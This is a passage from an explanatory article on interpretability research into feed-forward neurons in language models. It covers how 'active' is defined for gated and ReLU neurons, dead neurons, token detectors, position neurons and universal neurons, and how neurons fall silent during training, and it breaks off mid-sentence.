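# Dead, Language-Specific and Task-Specific Neurons in Large Models: What Activation Patterns Show

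## What a neuron is and when it counts as active

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Nearly all are transformers, in which successive layers turn a list of numbers for each token into a prediction. Each layer contains thousands of small units called neurons. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, counted about 352,000 neurons in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2 and 2.29 million in the 70-billion-parameter version.

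For any one token, some neurons take large values and many take values at or near zero. Researchers have found neurons that responded to none of the text they tried, neurons that respond mostly to French, and neurons that matter mostly for arithmetic. Whether such a pattern shows a neuron's function depends on what effect the neuron's value has and on what counts as responding, which is not obvious.

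### Inside the feed-forward layer

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it in two stages. The attention part first brings in information from the vectors of other tokens. The feed-forward part, which contains the neurons, then processes each token's vector separately.

Each neuron has a vector of input weights, as long as the token's vector. The layer multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results (a dot product), which gives a large number when the token's vector points in the same direction as the input weights. An activation function then reshapes that number, and the result is the neuron's value. Finally the value scales a second vector, the neuron's output weights, and the layer adds the scaled output vectors of all its neurons to the residual stream. Leaving out constant bias terms, for a token vector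 $x$ and $n$ neurons:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here $k_i$ holds the input weights of neuron $i$, $v_i$ holds its output weights, and $f$ is the activation function. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) interpret this formula as a kind of memory in which $k_i$ is a key that matches some pattern in the text and $v_i$ is the content returned when the key matches. In their example, one neuron responds to phrases that describe a period of time and end in "a", and its output weights favour "while" as the next word.

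They also tested the idea on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. They sampled 160 neurons, collected the 25 training passages that produced each neuron's highest values, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. This is decent evidence that activations carry meaning. But the students only saw passages from the top of each neuron's range, so the experiment doesn't show what a neuron does with ordinary text that gives it moderate values.

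Most current models use a more complicated neuron. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the single input projection with two and multiplied their results:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{SiLU}(x\cdot g_i)\,(x\cdot u_i)\,v_i$$

The gate weights $g_i$ feed an activation function, here SiLU, while the weights $u_i$ give a second, linear projection (often called the "up" projection). This design is called SwiGLU. It needs three weight matrices where the plain layer needs two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the comparison fair. The models still predicted text better than those with the plain layer, and Shazeer offered no explanation for this. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Prox* that SwiGLU is still the most widely adopted gated design, used in models including Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral.

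Unlike a plain neuron, a gated neuron can either add or subtract the same content, depending on its input. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a hypothetical neuron whose gate opens when the next word is likely to be a verb, and whose second projection measures how strongly the residual stream already points towards the word "review". When the gate is open, the neuron adds more of "review" if the stream points towards it, and subtracts "review" if the stream points away, because the second projection is then negative. A strongly negative value is therefore as much a response as a strongly positive one.

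### Drawing the line between active and inactive

ReLU, the oldest of the common activation functions, makes it unambiguous whether a neuron is active. It returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$. A plain neuron at zero adds nothing to the residual stream, whatever its output weights are. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studied Meta's OPT models, which use ReLU, and could therefore define "activated" as "non-zero".

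GELU and SiLU, which have largely displaced ReLU, are smooth curves with a similar overall shape:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z)=z\,\Phi(z),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

($\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. SiLU is the same function as Swish with its usual setting.) Both curves dip slightly below zero for moderately negative inputs, so that SiLU turns −1 into about −0.27, and approach zero again as the input gets more negative, but their outputs are almost never exactly zero. In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) found exact zeros in 94.8% of activations in 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with ReLU, and in 0.0002% in those trained with SiLU. The measurements in *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026) are similar, with about 86% zeros for a squared ReLU and roughly one zero in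 85 million values for SwiGLU.

In the literal sense, then, practically every neuron in a modern model is active on practically every token. Anyone who wants to call some of them inactive has to pick a cut-off and, for a gated neuron, decide whether to measure the gate value, the second projection, or the product of the two. Here are three made-up neurons responding to the same token.

| Neuron | Input to the gate | Gate value (after SiLU) | Second projection | Product |
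|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.76 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| B | −1.0 | −0.27 | −6.0 | 1.61 |
| C | 2.0 | 1.76 | −1.0 | −1.76 |

Which neurons count as active depends on the criterion, even when their values stay the same. If the gate value must be above zero, A and C are active. If the second projection must be above zero, only A is active. If the product must be positive, A and B are active. If the product must be at least 0.5 in absolute value, B and C are active.

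Neuron B is hard to classify because its gate appears closed but its contribution is large. Such cases occur in real models. Yin and Li (2026), in *SGA-Sparse*, point out that a neuron with a small gate value can still be important when its second projection is large. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which the slightly negative part of the curve clearly mattered.

Published work uses several of these conventions. Tang and colleagues count a neuron as active when its gate value exceeds zero. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, count it as active when the product is positive. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) averages the absolute value of the product over the tokens of a prompt, which measures how strongly the neuron activates and leaves the decision about whether it counts as active for later.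 Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, set a separate threshold for each token. They keep the largest entries until these account for a chosen share of the total absolute value, and treat the rest as zero.

The sign of the product is the hardest of these criteria to defend, for a reason that follows from a remark by Gerstner and Schütze. If the sign of every number in $u_i$ and in $v_i$ is flipped, the two changes cancel and the layer's output stays the same, but every positive product becomes negative. A neuron can therefore count as active in one model and inactive in another that computes the same function. The flip does not change the sign of the gate or the absolute value of the product.

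The absolute product also has the most direct meaning because it scales the output vector, and Liu and colleagues treat it as the natural measure of a neuron's importance for a token. It is still slightly inaccurate, because the length of what the neuron adds is the absolute product times the length of $v_i$. A neuron with a small product and a long output vector can therefore add more than one with a larger product and a short vector. Ye and colleagues correct for this in one variant of their method.

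Ye and colleagues call a neuron "alive" if its product is positive at least once in a text sample. By this definition, almost no neurons were dead in the layers they measured. 99.9% were alive in a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, and 100%, after rounding, in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. But passing this test reveals very little about what a neuron does, because networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, also scored 100%.

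### The classes of neurons

Most definitions of neuron classes in this field start from activation frequency, the share of tokens in a text sample on which a neuron counts as active.

- A dead neuron does not respond at all on the sample, or meets some other stated test of lasting inactivity.
- A rarely active neuron responds to a small share of tokens. Token detectors, which respond to a few particular tokens, are an example.
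- An always active neuron responds to all or nearly all tokens, whatever the text is about.
- A language-specific neuron responds differently to one language, or a few, than to the rest. Tang and colleagues select theirs with the LAPE score, which is low when a neuron is active mostly in one or two languages.
- A task neuron has a high score on some measure that ties it to one task or family of tasks, such as arithmetic.
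- A modality neuron belongs to a model that handles several kinds of input, and has a tie to one of them, such as images or text.

Unlike a neuron's weights, these labels depend on the text sample and the threshold. A neuron that responds only to Vietnamese will look dead on a sample of English and computer code, and a neuron that counts as "always active" at a threshold of zero may not at a threshold of 0.1.

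Take "dead", which sounds the most absolute. Voita and colleagues applied the label to neurons that stayed at zero throughout more than 20 million tokens of varied text, and they acknowledged that some of these might respond to patterns too rare to turn up. The possible rate is easy to work out. If a neuron responds to a share $p$ of tokens, and we treat tokens as independent, the chance of seeing no response in $N$ tokens is $(1-p)^N$, or about $e^{-pN}$. For 20 million tokens this stays above 5% as long as $p$ is below roughly one in 7 million. So total silence on that sample is compatible with a neuron that would respond over a hundred times in a billion tokens. (Real tokens come in clumps by topic, which makes the sample less informative still.)

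Lomeli and colleagues define "dead" by a neuron's weights instead. They call a neuron dead when the length of its row of gate weights is less than a thousandth of the layer's average. This test needs no text, and it may not pick out the same neurons as a test based on activations, since a neuron above the threshold can still fail to respond to anything in a given corpus.

Task neurons have a similar problem. The averaging method in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* measures how strongly a neuron responds during a task. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, instead estimate how much each neuron contributes to the right answer and select the top 0.1%. A neuron could easily be selected by one method and not the other. Taking the top 0.1% also always selects some neurons, even in a model that has no specialised ones, so the selection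 itself is not evidence of specialisation.

### Superposition

One reason to study neurons rather than individual coordinates of the residual stream is that the residual stream's coordinates are arbitrary. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that one could rotate a word embedding or the residual stream, undo the rotation in the next set of weights, and get the same model with entirely different coordinates. This doesn't work in the feed-forward layer because the activation function acts on each coordinate separately, which somewhat encourages features to line up with neurons. A feature here loosely means a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French".

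Superposition often outweighs this incentive. A network in superposition stores more features than it has neurons, so one neuron takes part in several features. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features that seldom occur together can share dimensions with little interference. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) argues by counting that when there are more features than neurons, the features can't each have a neuron to themselves.

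This makes activation patterns harder to interpret. If a neuron helps represent both French text and chemical formulas, its activation frequency doesn't show how often either feature occurs. Elhage and colleagues said it is unclear how far their toy results apply to real networks, but they also reported that neurons matching a single clean feature seem to be rare in large language models.

### Perplexity, attribution and ablation

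To find out whether a neuron matters, researchers need a measure of how well the model is doing. The usual one is perplexity, which comes from the probability $p$ that the model gave to each token $z_t$ that actually came next:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(z_t\mid z_{<t})\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the average loss over $T$ tokens. One model in *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* has a loss of 2.628 and therefore a perplexity of 13.85, about the same as guessing evenly among 14 tokens at every step. If a model's perplexity on French text rises after some change to the model, it has become worse at predicting French, but the rise alone doesn't explain why.

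Attribution estimates how much each neuron contributed to an output. Han and colleagues do it with pairs of nearly identical problems, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They record each neuron's value $a_i$ on the original problem and $a_i'$ on the alternative, and calculate

$$\text{attribution}_i \approx (a_i'-a_i)\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial a_i}$$

where $D$ is the gap between the model's raw scores for the two answers. The derivative is the rate at which the gap changes when the neuron's value is nudged. A neuron with a large value that is the same for both problems gets a score of zero, which is a real advantage over counting activations. The drawback is that the formula extends a straight line from one point of a very curved function. It is quick, covering every neuron at once, but it remains an estimate of what would happen if someone replaced the neuron's value.

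Ablation actually replaces the value and runs the model again. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set out the main versions. Write $a(x)$ for a neuron's value on input $x$:

- zero ablation puts in 0;
- mean ablation puts in the neuron's average value over a set of inputs;
- counterfactual ablation puts in $a(x')$, the neuron's value on an altered input $x'$ that resembles $x$ but lacks the information that the task depends on.

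For a sentence in which Mary gives John an apple, the altered input could be the same sentence with different names. The neuron then still receives the information that the sentence is about giving, and loses only the information about who is involved.

The replacement value matters because ablation can do damage in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that later layers needed, and this is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. Spoofing gives later layers misleading information, perhaps a value that never occurs alongside the rest of the input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for the model. Zero is common for a ReLU neuron that is usually silent, but later layers may never have received it from a gated neuron that hovers around 3 on all text. Counterfactual ablation stays closer to normal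 conditions but requires constructing a suitable altered input for every task. The choice among the three methods can change how large an effect appears.

### Four questions about a neuron

Counting a neuron's activations over a large corpus shows whether it responds at all, for that corpus and that threshold. Repeating the count during training shows when it stops responding. Skipping the weakest neuron responses shows how many the model needs to process a given token.

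To test whether a neuron responds selectively, researchers compare its activations across languages, tasks or kinds of input. A clear difference doesn't establish that the neuron does anything important. It could respond to every French token and have an output vector that duplicates what a hundred other neurons contribute.

Ablation tests whether the model depends on the neuron. If ablating it raises perplexity sharply on French and leaves it unchanged on everything else, the case for a French neuron is much stronger, though the concern about spoofing still applies.

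Researchers can also test whether amplifying a neuron's value or retraining its weights changes the model's behaviour. Success is useful in practice, but it can mislead researchers about what the neuron normally does, because pushing a value far outside its usual range may affect the output by a route that the unmodified model never uses. To find the normal route, researchers have to trace how the neuron's output feeds into later parts of the network.

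## Counting activations over a corpus: dead neurons, token detectors and position neurons

The most direct way to study neurons is to run a model over a large body of text and record when each one is active. Voita and colleagues did this for OPT models with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. The method takes little compute because it needs only forward passes, the ordinary computation that turns text into predictions. They ran all the main experiments on a single GPU by loading one layer at a time. However, their results come from an older kind of network, since OPT uses ReLU.

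### Silent neurons in the OPT models

Voita and colleagues looked for dead neurons using 20 million tokens from Wikipedia, Reddit, Hacker News, Stack Exchange, computer code, maths exercises, legal documents, medical abstracts and the proceedings of the European Parliament. In some layers of the 66B model, over 70% of the neurons stayed at zero on every token.

The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network. In the layers with the most dead neurons, the remaining neurons also activated most rarely. Bigger OPT models had more dead neurons, and their remaining neurons were active on fewer tokens.

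The exception was the 350M model, which had no dead neurons. It also differs in where it applies layer normalisation, the operation transformers use to rescale their vectors and keep the numbers in a manageable range. The other OPT models rescale a copy of the residual stream on its way into each attention or feed-forward block, while the 350M model rescales the residual stream itself after each block has added its output. Voita and colleagues suggest that this explains the lack of dead neurons. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it by training two models that differ only in this respect.

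### What silence proves

If a neuron responds to none of $N$ independent tokens, its true activation frequency is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence, because $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3$. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 20 million tokens, the bound is 1.5 in 10 million, again roughly one in 7 million. A neuron with that frequency would still respond to about 27,000 of the 180 billion tokens in OPT's training data.

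The assumption of independence is also wrong for text, and it makes the bound look tighter than it is. Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter (2009), in *Beyond Word Frequency*, compared the words "theory" and "also" in an online discussion group about evolution. Both were equally common overall, but "theory" appeared in dense clusters separated by long gaps, while the distribution of "also" was much closer to random. They point out that an estimate of how common "theory" is from a small sample would depend heavily on where the sample was drawn. Serrano, Flammini and Menczer (2009), in *Modeling Statistical Properties of Written Text*, likewise treat bursts of rare words within particular documents as a basic property of writing. A neuron that responds to a clustered word will also activate in clusters.

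Suppose a neuron's responses come in bursts of $k$ on average, and only the bursts are independent. If the neuron never responds in $N$ tokens, the bound on the frequency of bursts is $3/N$, and the bound on the frequency of responses is $3k/N$. With bursts of 20, the bound for 20 million tokens rises 20-fold, to 3 in a million. In the extreme case, a neuron responds all the way through one kind of document. If documents average 2,000 tokens, the sample contains only 10,000 of them, and a neuron that never responds in the sample could still respond to 3 in every 10,000 documents. These bounds apply only to text like that in the sample.

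### Token detectors

Many of the living neurons in the first half of the network respond to very few different tokens. Using a smaller sample of over 5 million tokens, Voita and colleagues counted how many different tokens it takes to account for 95% of each neuron's activations. In the largest models, one to five tokens were enough for a substantial share of neurons.

That alone doesn't make a neuron a detector of those tokens, so they applied a stricter test:

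1. Take the neurons for which one to five tokens account for at least 95% of activations.
2. For each neuron, keep only the tokens that activate it at least 95% of the times they occur.
3. Call the neuron a token detector if the tokens that are left still account for at least 95% of its activations.

The second step is there to exclude neurons that depend on context. Imagine a neuron that is active 1,000 times, 970 of them on "weather". It passes the first step. But if "weather" occurs 5,000 times in the sample, the neuron is silent on most occurrences, so something else in the text must be deciding when it responds. (They left the marker that opens each text out of these counts, because it accounts for most of the activations of many neurons.)

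The 66B model had 5,351 token detectors, a small minority of its neurons, since a single layer has more than 35,000. Each detector usually responds to several forms of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles".

The detectors in different layers mostly respond to different tokens. No layer of the 66B model covered more than about 1,500 tokens, but all the layers together covered over 10,000. Voita and colleagues compare this to an ensemble, in which the layers split the work instead of each building on the last. They found the same pattern across layers for three-token sequences, using a similar test that allowed up to 50 sequences per neuron. The number of detected sequences rose sharply at 30 billion parameters.

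To find out what these neurons do when they respond, Voita and colleagues compared each detector's output weights with the vector for every token in the vocabulary. A positive match means the neuron pushes the prediction towards that token, and a negative match means it pushes away. A "weather" detector in layer 5 pushes towards "patterns" and "conditions", which are likely next words, and away from "weather" itself. A "school" detector in layer 10 pushes towards "district", "girl" and "boy" and away from "school". A detector for "he" and "him" pushes hardest away from "his", which is not among its listed triggers.

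Over 80% of the detectors had output weights that pointed away from their own trigger tokens. Voita and colleagues interpreted this as a mechanism for erasing the current token from the residual stream, which starts as a representation of that token and must become a prediction of the next one. They believed this was the first known case of a component that specialises in removing information from the stream.

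The baseline for the 80% figure is about 50%, because a random vector points away from any given token about half the time. With 5,351 detectors, the difference is far too large to be luck, but the tendency is less universal than 80% suggests. The evidence also comes entirely from the weights. The study did not switch off any detectors to test whether the current word then remained in the residual stream, and dozens of later layers could amplify or cancel an early layer's output.

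### Why so many neurons would be idle

Voita and colleagues offer an explanation for both the dead neurons and the detectors. Early layers deal mostly with shallow patterns such as individual words, which are limited in number. A large model has enough neurons to give many of these patterns a neuron of their own and still have some left over. Later layers deal with meanings, which far outnumber the neurons, so each neuron there has to help represent several and is active much more often.

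This explanation fits the main results, including the growth of dead neurons with model size, but it fits some of the details less well. OPT's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and the 66B model had detectors for only roughly a fifth of them. If neurons were left over because the shallow patterns had run out, it's odd that most tokens had no detector. Perhaps a dedicated neuron isn't useful for most tokens, but then we would need to explain which patterns it is useful for. The 350M model is also hard to explain. It was trained on similar text, presumably with the same shallow patterns, yet it had no dead neurons.

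Another problem is that the explanation can't be tested by finding out whether the silent neurons are truly dead, because either result would support it. Truly dead neurons would fit the explanation, but Voita and colleagues argue that neurons responding to text too unusual to appear in the sample would support it even more, because each would be another neuron dedicated to one pattern.

One could test this explanation by training several models that differ only in the width of their early layers. If patterns are scarce, the number of detected tokens should level off as the layers get wider, and nearly all of the extra neurons should end up dead. One could also keep the width fixed and train on more languages, which adds shallow patterns and should reduce the number of dead neurons. Alternatively, many of these neurons may have stopped responding by accident during training and been unable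 to recover. Their number would then depend more on training settings than on the text. Counting activations in a finished model can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### Position neurons

While looking for dead neurons, Voita and colleagues noticed some that were silent except at the first few positions of a text, whatever the text was. This led them to search for neurons whose activity depends on a token's position. They used full-length inputs of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, maths exercises and code, and calculated the mutual information between position and activity, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

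$$I=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f_t\log\frac{f_t}{f}+(1-f_t)\log\frac{1-f_t}{1-f}\right]$$

Here $T$ is 2,048, $f_t$ is the neuron's activation frequency at position $t$, and $f$ is its frequency over all positions. If the frequency is the same at every position, every logarithm is zero, so the total is zero. With natural logarithms, the maximum is about 0.69, which occurs when a neuron is always active at half of the positions and never active at the others.

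Voita and colleagues selected neurons with a score above 0.05, well below the maximum. A neuron that is active on 80% of tokens in the first half of a text and 40% in the second half scores about 0.09 and is selected, although its activity must still depend heavily on the words. The threshold excludes a neuron that is always active at the first ten positions and never again, because it scores only about 0.03 even though position completely determines its activity. The threshold may therefore miss some of the neurons that prompted the search. It works as a first filter, but better evidence comes from examining how often the selected neurons are active at each position and checking that the pattern is the same for encyclopedia articles, maths and code.

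The second layer of the 125M model has ten position neurons that switch on and off at regular intervals along the text. Their intervals are similar but shifted, so together they cover every position and none is redundant. Oscillating neurons like these were the most common kind of position neuron in models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters. Larger models had none, and their position neurons had broader patterns, such as being silent before a certain point.

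Voita and colleagues also trained two small models from scratch, one of them without position encoding, the extra input that marks each token's position. The model without it still developed position neurons, but none that oscillated. In the other model, oscillating neurons appeared only late in training, between 150,000 and 300,000 batches.

Position neurons don't fit Geva and colleagues' view of the feed-forward layer as a memory. They respond regardless of the text's content, and their output weights don't seem to promote any meaningful set of words. They presumably supply information to later layers, but activation counts don't show how those layers use it.

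### Neurons that recur across training runs

These findings all come from one family of models, so token detectors and position neurons could be quirks of a particular training run. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested this on five copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. They recorded every neuron's values on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one copy, they then searched each of the other four for the neuron whose values rose and fell most closely with it.

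With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match will look fairly good even by accident. They therefore subtracted a baseline to get what they call the excess correlation:

$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)}-\max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\right)$$

The first term is the correlation between neuron $i$ and its best match in copy $m$. The second is the correlation with the best match after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer of that copy, so that individual neurons no longer have any meaning of their own. They labelled a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, and acknowledged that no principled threshold exists.

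Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium (a little over 1%) passed. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement on GPT-2 Small with 5 million tokens and got 5.7% late in training. Their figure is probably higher partly because they compared models in pairs instead of averaging over four. With a threshold of 0.4 the share was 11.3%, and with 0.6 it was 2.4%. So most neurons don't recur at any of these thresholds, even under conditions chosen to make a match as likely as possible.

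The neurons that do recur include the two kinds found in OPT, even though GPT-2 uses a different activation function. The most common universal neurons were unigram neurons, which respond to one word or fragment of a word and sit mostly in the first two layers. For 18 of the 26 letters, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that responds most strongly to the letter on its own and less strongly to tokens that start with it. Position neurons also recurred, in the first three layers. Other families had no counterpart in the OPT study. Some respond to the previous token, for example when it contains a comma, others to grammatical features such as plurals and negation, and others to topics, such as places in Canada or Japan, or to any text that isn't in English.

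The input to a universal neuron was usually negative and occasionally strongly positive, as one would expect if the neuron responded to a single feature. The inputs to other neurons roughly followed a bell curve. Neurons that were active on nearly all tokens were rarely universal, and almost all of them had input and output weights that pointed in nearly opposite directions, which Gurnee and colleagues list as a mystery.

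These tidy families are not typical. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt by Bills and colleagues to write explanations for the neurons of GPT-2. The explanations matched the actual behaviour well for more than 1,000 neurons but failed for the vast majority, partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

### Activity and effect

Activation counts don't measure the direction or size of a neuron's effect, or whether other neurons duplicate it. GPT-2 has good examples of each limitation.

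Gurnee and colleagues found prediction neurons in the model's later layers, which raise the probability of a related set of tokens such as years, and suppression neurons, which lower it. The suppression neurons were far more active when the next token belonged to the set. Someone who only counted activations could therefore see a suppression neuron respond just before years and wrongly conclude that it makes the model more likely to predict them. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that such neurons respond when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that several neurons, some raising the probability and others lowering it, produce a better-calibrated prediction than one could alone.

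Other neurons have almost no direct effect on any particular token but still influence the model's output. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium had very large weights, but its output barely favoured any word over another. When Gurnee and colleagues forced it to high values, the final layer normalisation shrank the rest of the signal, which flattened the model's probabilities but left their ranking mostly unchanged. The neuron seems to lower the model's confidence. They called it an entropy neuron, but warned that the mechanism may be more complicated because raising its value sometimes had the opposite effect. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues later studied these neurons in more detail in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* and also traced their influence to the final normalisation.

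Redundancy is harder to judge. GPT-2 Medium has many universal neurons that look like near-copies, including 105 that respond to the marker at the start of a text, yet very few of them have nearly the same weights. They may respond alike to common text and differently to rare text, or each may make different small errors that average out across the group. Activation counts on ordinary text would look much the same in both cases.

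Nandan and colleagues tested how important universal neurons are by setting them to zero. This changed GPT-2 Small's predictions substantially, especially when the neurons were in the first layer. They report that removing all the non-universal neurons changed very little. That would mean the model barely uses about 94% of its feed-forward neurons, which is hard to believe. Universal neurons also tend to have unusually large weights, so removing one takes away more than removing an average neuron does. A comparison between equal numbers of universal and other neurons, matched by layer and weight size, would be easier to trust.

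## Following neurons through training: why some stop responding

OPT may have dead neurons because it has more neurons than patterns worth detecting, or because training silenced them. Studies that follow neurons through training mostly support the second explanation, but they also show that some silent neurons start responding again.

### Why a silent neuron can get stuck

In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the training program calculates the gradient of the loss: the rate at which the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. An optimizer then uses the gradient to adjust the weights. For a plain ReLU neuron with input weights $k$ and output weights $v$, the gradients are

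$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial k}=\sum_t \delta_t\,\mathbf{1}[x_t\cdot k>0]\,x_t,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v}=\sum_t \max(x_t\cdot k,0)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_t}$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector of token $t$, $y_t$ is the layer's output for that token, and $\delta_t$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the neuron's value. The bracketed term is 1 when the neuron's input is positive and 0 otherwise. If the input is negative on every token, every term in both sums is zero. The loss then has no gradient with respect to either set of weights, even if changing them could make the neuron useful.

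A gated neuron with a ReLU gate has the same problem. If the gate stays closed on every token, the gate weights, the second projection and the output weights all get zero gradients, according to the gradient formulas in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026).

*Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) calls a neuron dead if its output becomes and remains zero on the entire training set. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) uses a stricter definition, which requires a zero gradient on every input in the network's domain, including inputs that never occur in the data. Nobody can check either condition directly for a large language model, so researchers test a sample of inputs or look at the weights.

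The derivation explains why the neuron's own weights stop receiving gradient updates, but it doesn't prove that the neuron will stay inactive. Its inputs come from earlier parts of the network, which are still changing, so $x_t\cdot k$ may become positive again without any change in $k$. Training also routinely uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Multiplying $k$ by 0.9999 brings $x_t\cdot k$ closer to zero but doesn't change its sign, so this shrinking can't reactivate the neuron. If the neuron never recovers, its weights should therefore end up tiny.

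Lomeli and colleagues found such weights in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with ReLU gates, where a large fraction of the rows of gate weights shrank below the team's cut-off for dead neurons. These dead rows disappeared when the team used SiLU for most of training and switched to ReLU only at the end. That fits the derivation, because SiLU has a small but non-zero slope for most negative inputs (about −0.03 at an input of −5), so a neuron with negative inputs still receives some gradient.

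Weight decay is a plausible cause of the tiny rows, but it may not be enough to explain them. The paper lists two learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each weight change). Over the whole run, decay alone would shrink an abandoned row about a thousandfold at the higher rate, but only about sevenfold at the lower one.

### Neurons that switch off and back on

Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, followed neurons through the training of a small language model with six layers and 32,768 ReLU neurons per layer. They recorded which neurons were active at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens and compared the first batch with the end of training.

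| Layer | Active in first batch | Switched on by the end | Switched off by the end | Active at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 0.05% | 83.8% | 13.2% |
| 2 | 93.2% | 1.7% | 15.6% | 79.3% |
| 3 | 90.9% | 2.6% | 22.5% | 71.0% |
| 4 | 89.0% | 4.3% | 20.2% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 88.2% | 8.5% | 10.6% | 86.1% |
| 6 | 87.5% | 12.2% | 3.8% | 95.6% |

In the last layer, 12.5% of neurons were silent in the first batch, and nearly all of these were active by the end. In the first layer, almost none of the initially silent neurons became active, and most of the others fell silent. The large losses in the first layer resemble the pattern in OPT, where the dead neurons were all in the first half of the network. But in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, Douglas and Yu (2018) found that activity in ReLU networks that classify small photographs tended to fall from the input layer towards the output layer.

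The revivals are weaker evidence against the classic account than they seem, because a neuron that is silent on 8,192 tokens may still have responded to other training text and received gradients from it. The results do show that silence on one early batch is poor evidence that a neuron is permanently dead.

A neuron's inactivity was much more informative later in training. At step 50,000 of a million, Wild and Anderson identified the neurons that were inactive in the current batch, about 30% of the total, and forced them to zero for the rest of the run. They found no statistical difference in accuracy from runs without this restriction. When they disabled the same share of neurons at random, performance collapsed. So by that point the model could do without the inactive neurons, even if a few of them would have responded to something later.

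### Was it an accident?

Wild and Anderson argue against the usual explanation for why neurons stop responding, which is that an unusual batch produces a large gradient that pushes a neuron too far to the negative side. Their argument rests partly on timing, since few neurons switched off during the first 8,000 steps, which included the peak of the learning rate, and many did so afterwards. If large weight changes were accidentally switching neurons off, one would expect the most neurons to switch off when the changes were largest.

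The delay still needs an explanation, but it doesn't show that neurons died while the weight changes were small. The learning rate rose for 5,000 steps and then declined along a cosine curve. If the decline covered the rest of the million steps, the rate was still above 99% of its peak at step 50,000, by which time the number of active neurons had settled. The wave of neuron deaths would then have happened at close to the maximum learning rate.

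Wild and Anderson's comparison of learning rates partly supports the accident explanation. With a peak rate of 0.001, 37.4% of first-layer neurons remained active, compared with 13.3% at the standard rate of 0.003. But at 0.005 the figure was 19.9%, so the trend isn't consistent. Some of this may be noise, since another run that they describe as using the standard setting ended with 22.7% active. One run at each rate is too few to settle the question.

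The best evidence that neurons fall silent systematically comes from a second round of training. Wild and Anderson counted the neurons each layer had used by the end of a run, then trained a new model with exactly that many in each layer. Each layer again used about the same share of its neurons, though the new model should have used nearly all of them if the silent neurons had been surplus. The first layer used 7,455 of 32,768 neurons in the first round and only 1,364 of 7,455 in the second. The smaller model also performed substantially worse.

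This counts against the idea that early layers simply run out of patterns to detect. Wild and Anderson suggest instead that each layer can use only a certain fraction of its randomly initialised neurons. A wider layer would then start with more usable neurons, which would explain why starting with fewer neurons hurt the model but disabling the silent ones at step 50,000 did not. But in separate runs at three widths, the wider models used a smaller share of their neurons, as we would expect if early layers do run out of patterns. Both explanations could be partly true.

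### Silencing neurons with a penalty

Cetin and colleagues, at the companies Sakana AI and NVIDIA, set out to make models faster by having fewer neurons active for each token. They trained gated ReLU models with between 0.5 and 2 billion parameters and added a penalty to the loss, proportional to the average absolute value of all the neurons:

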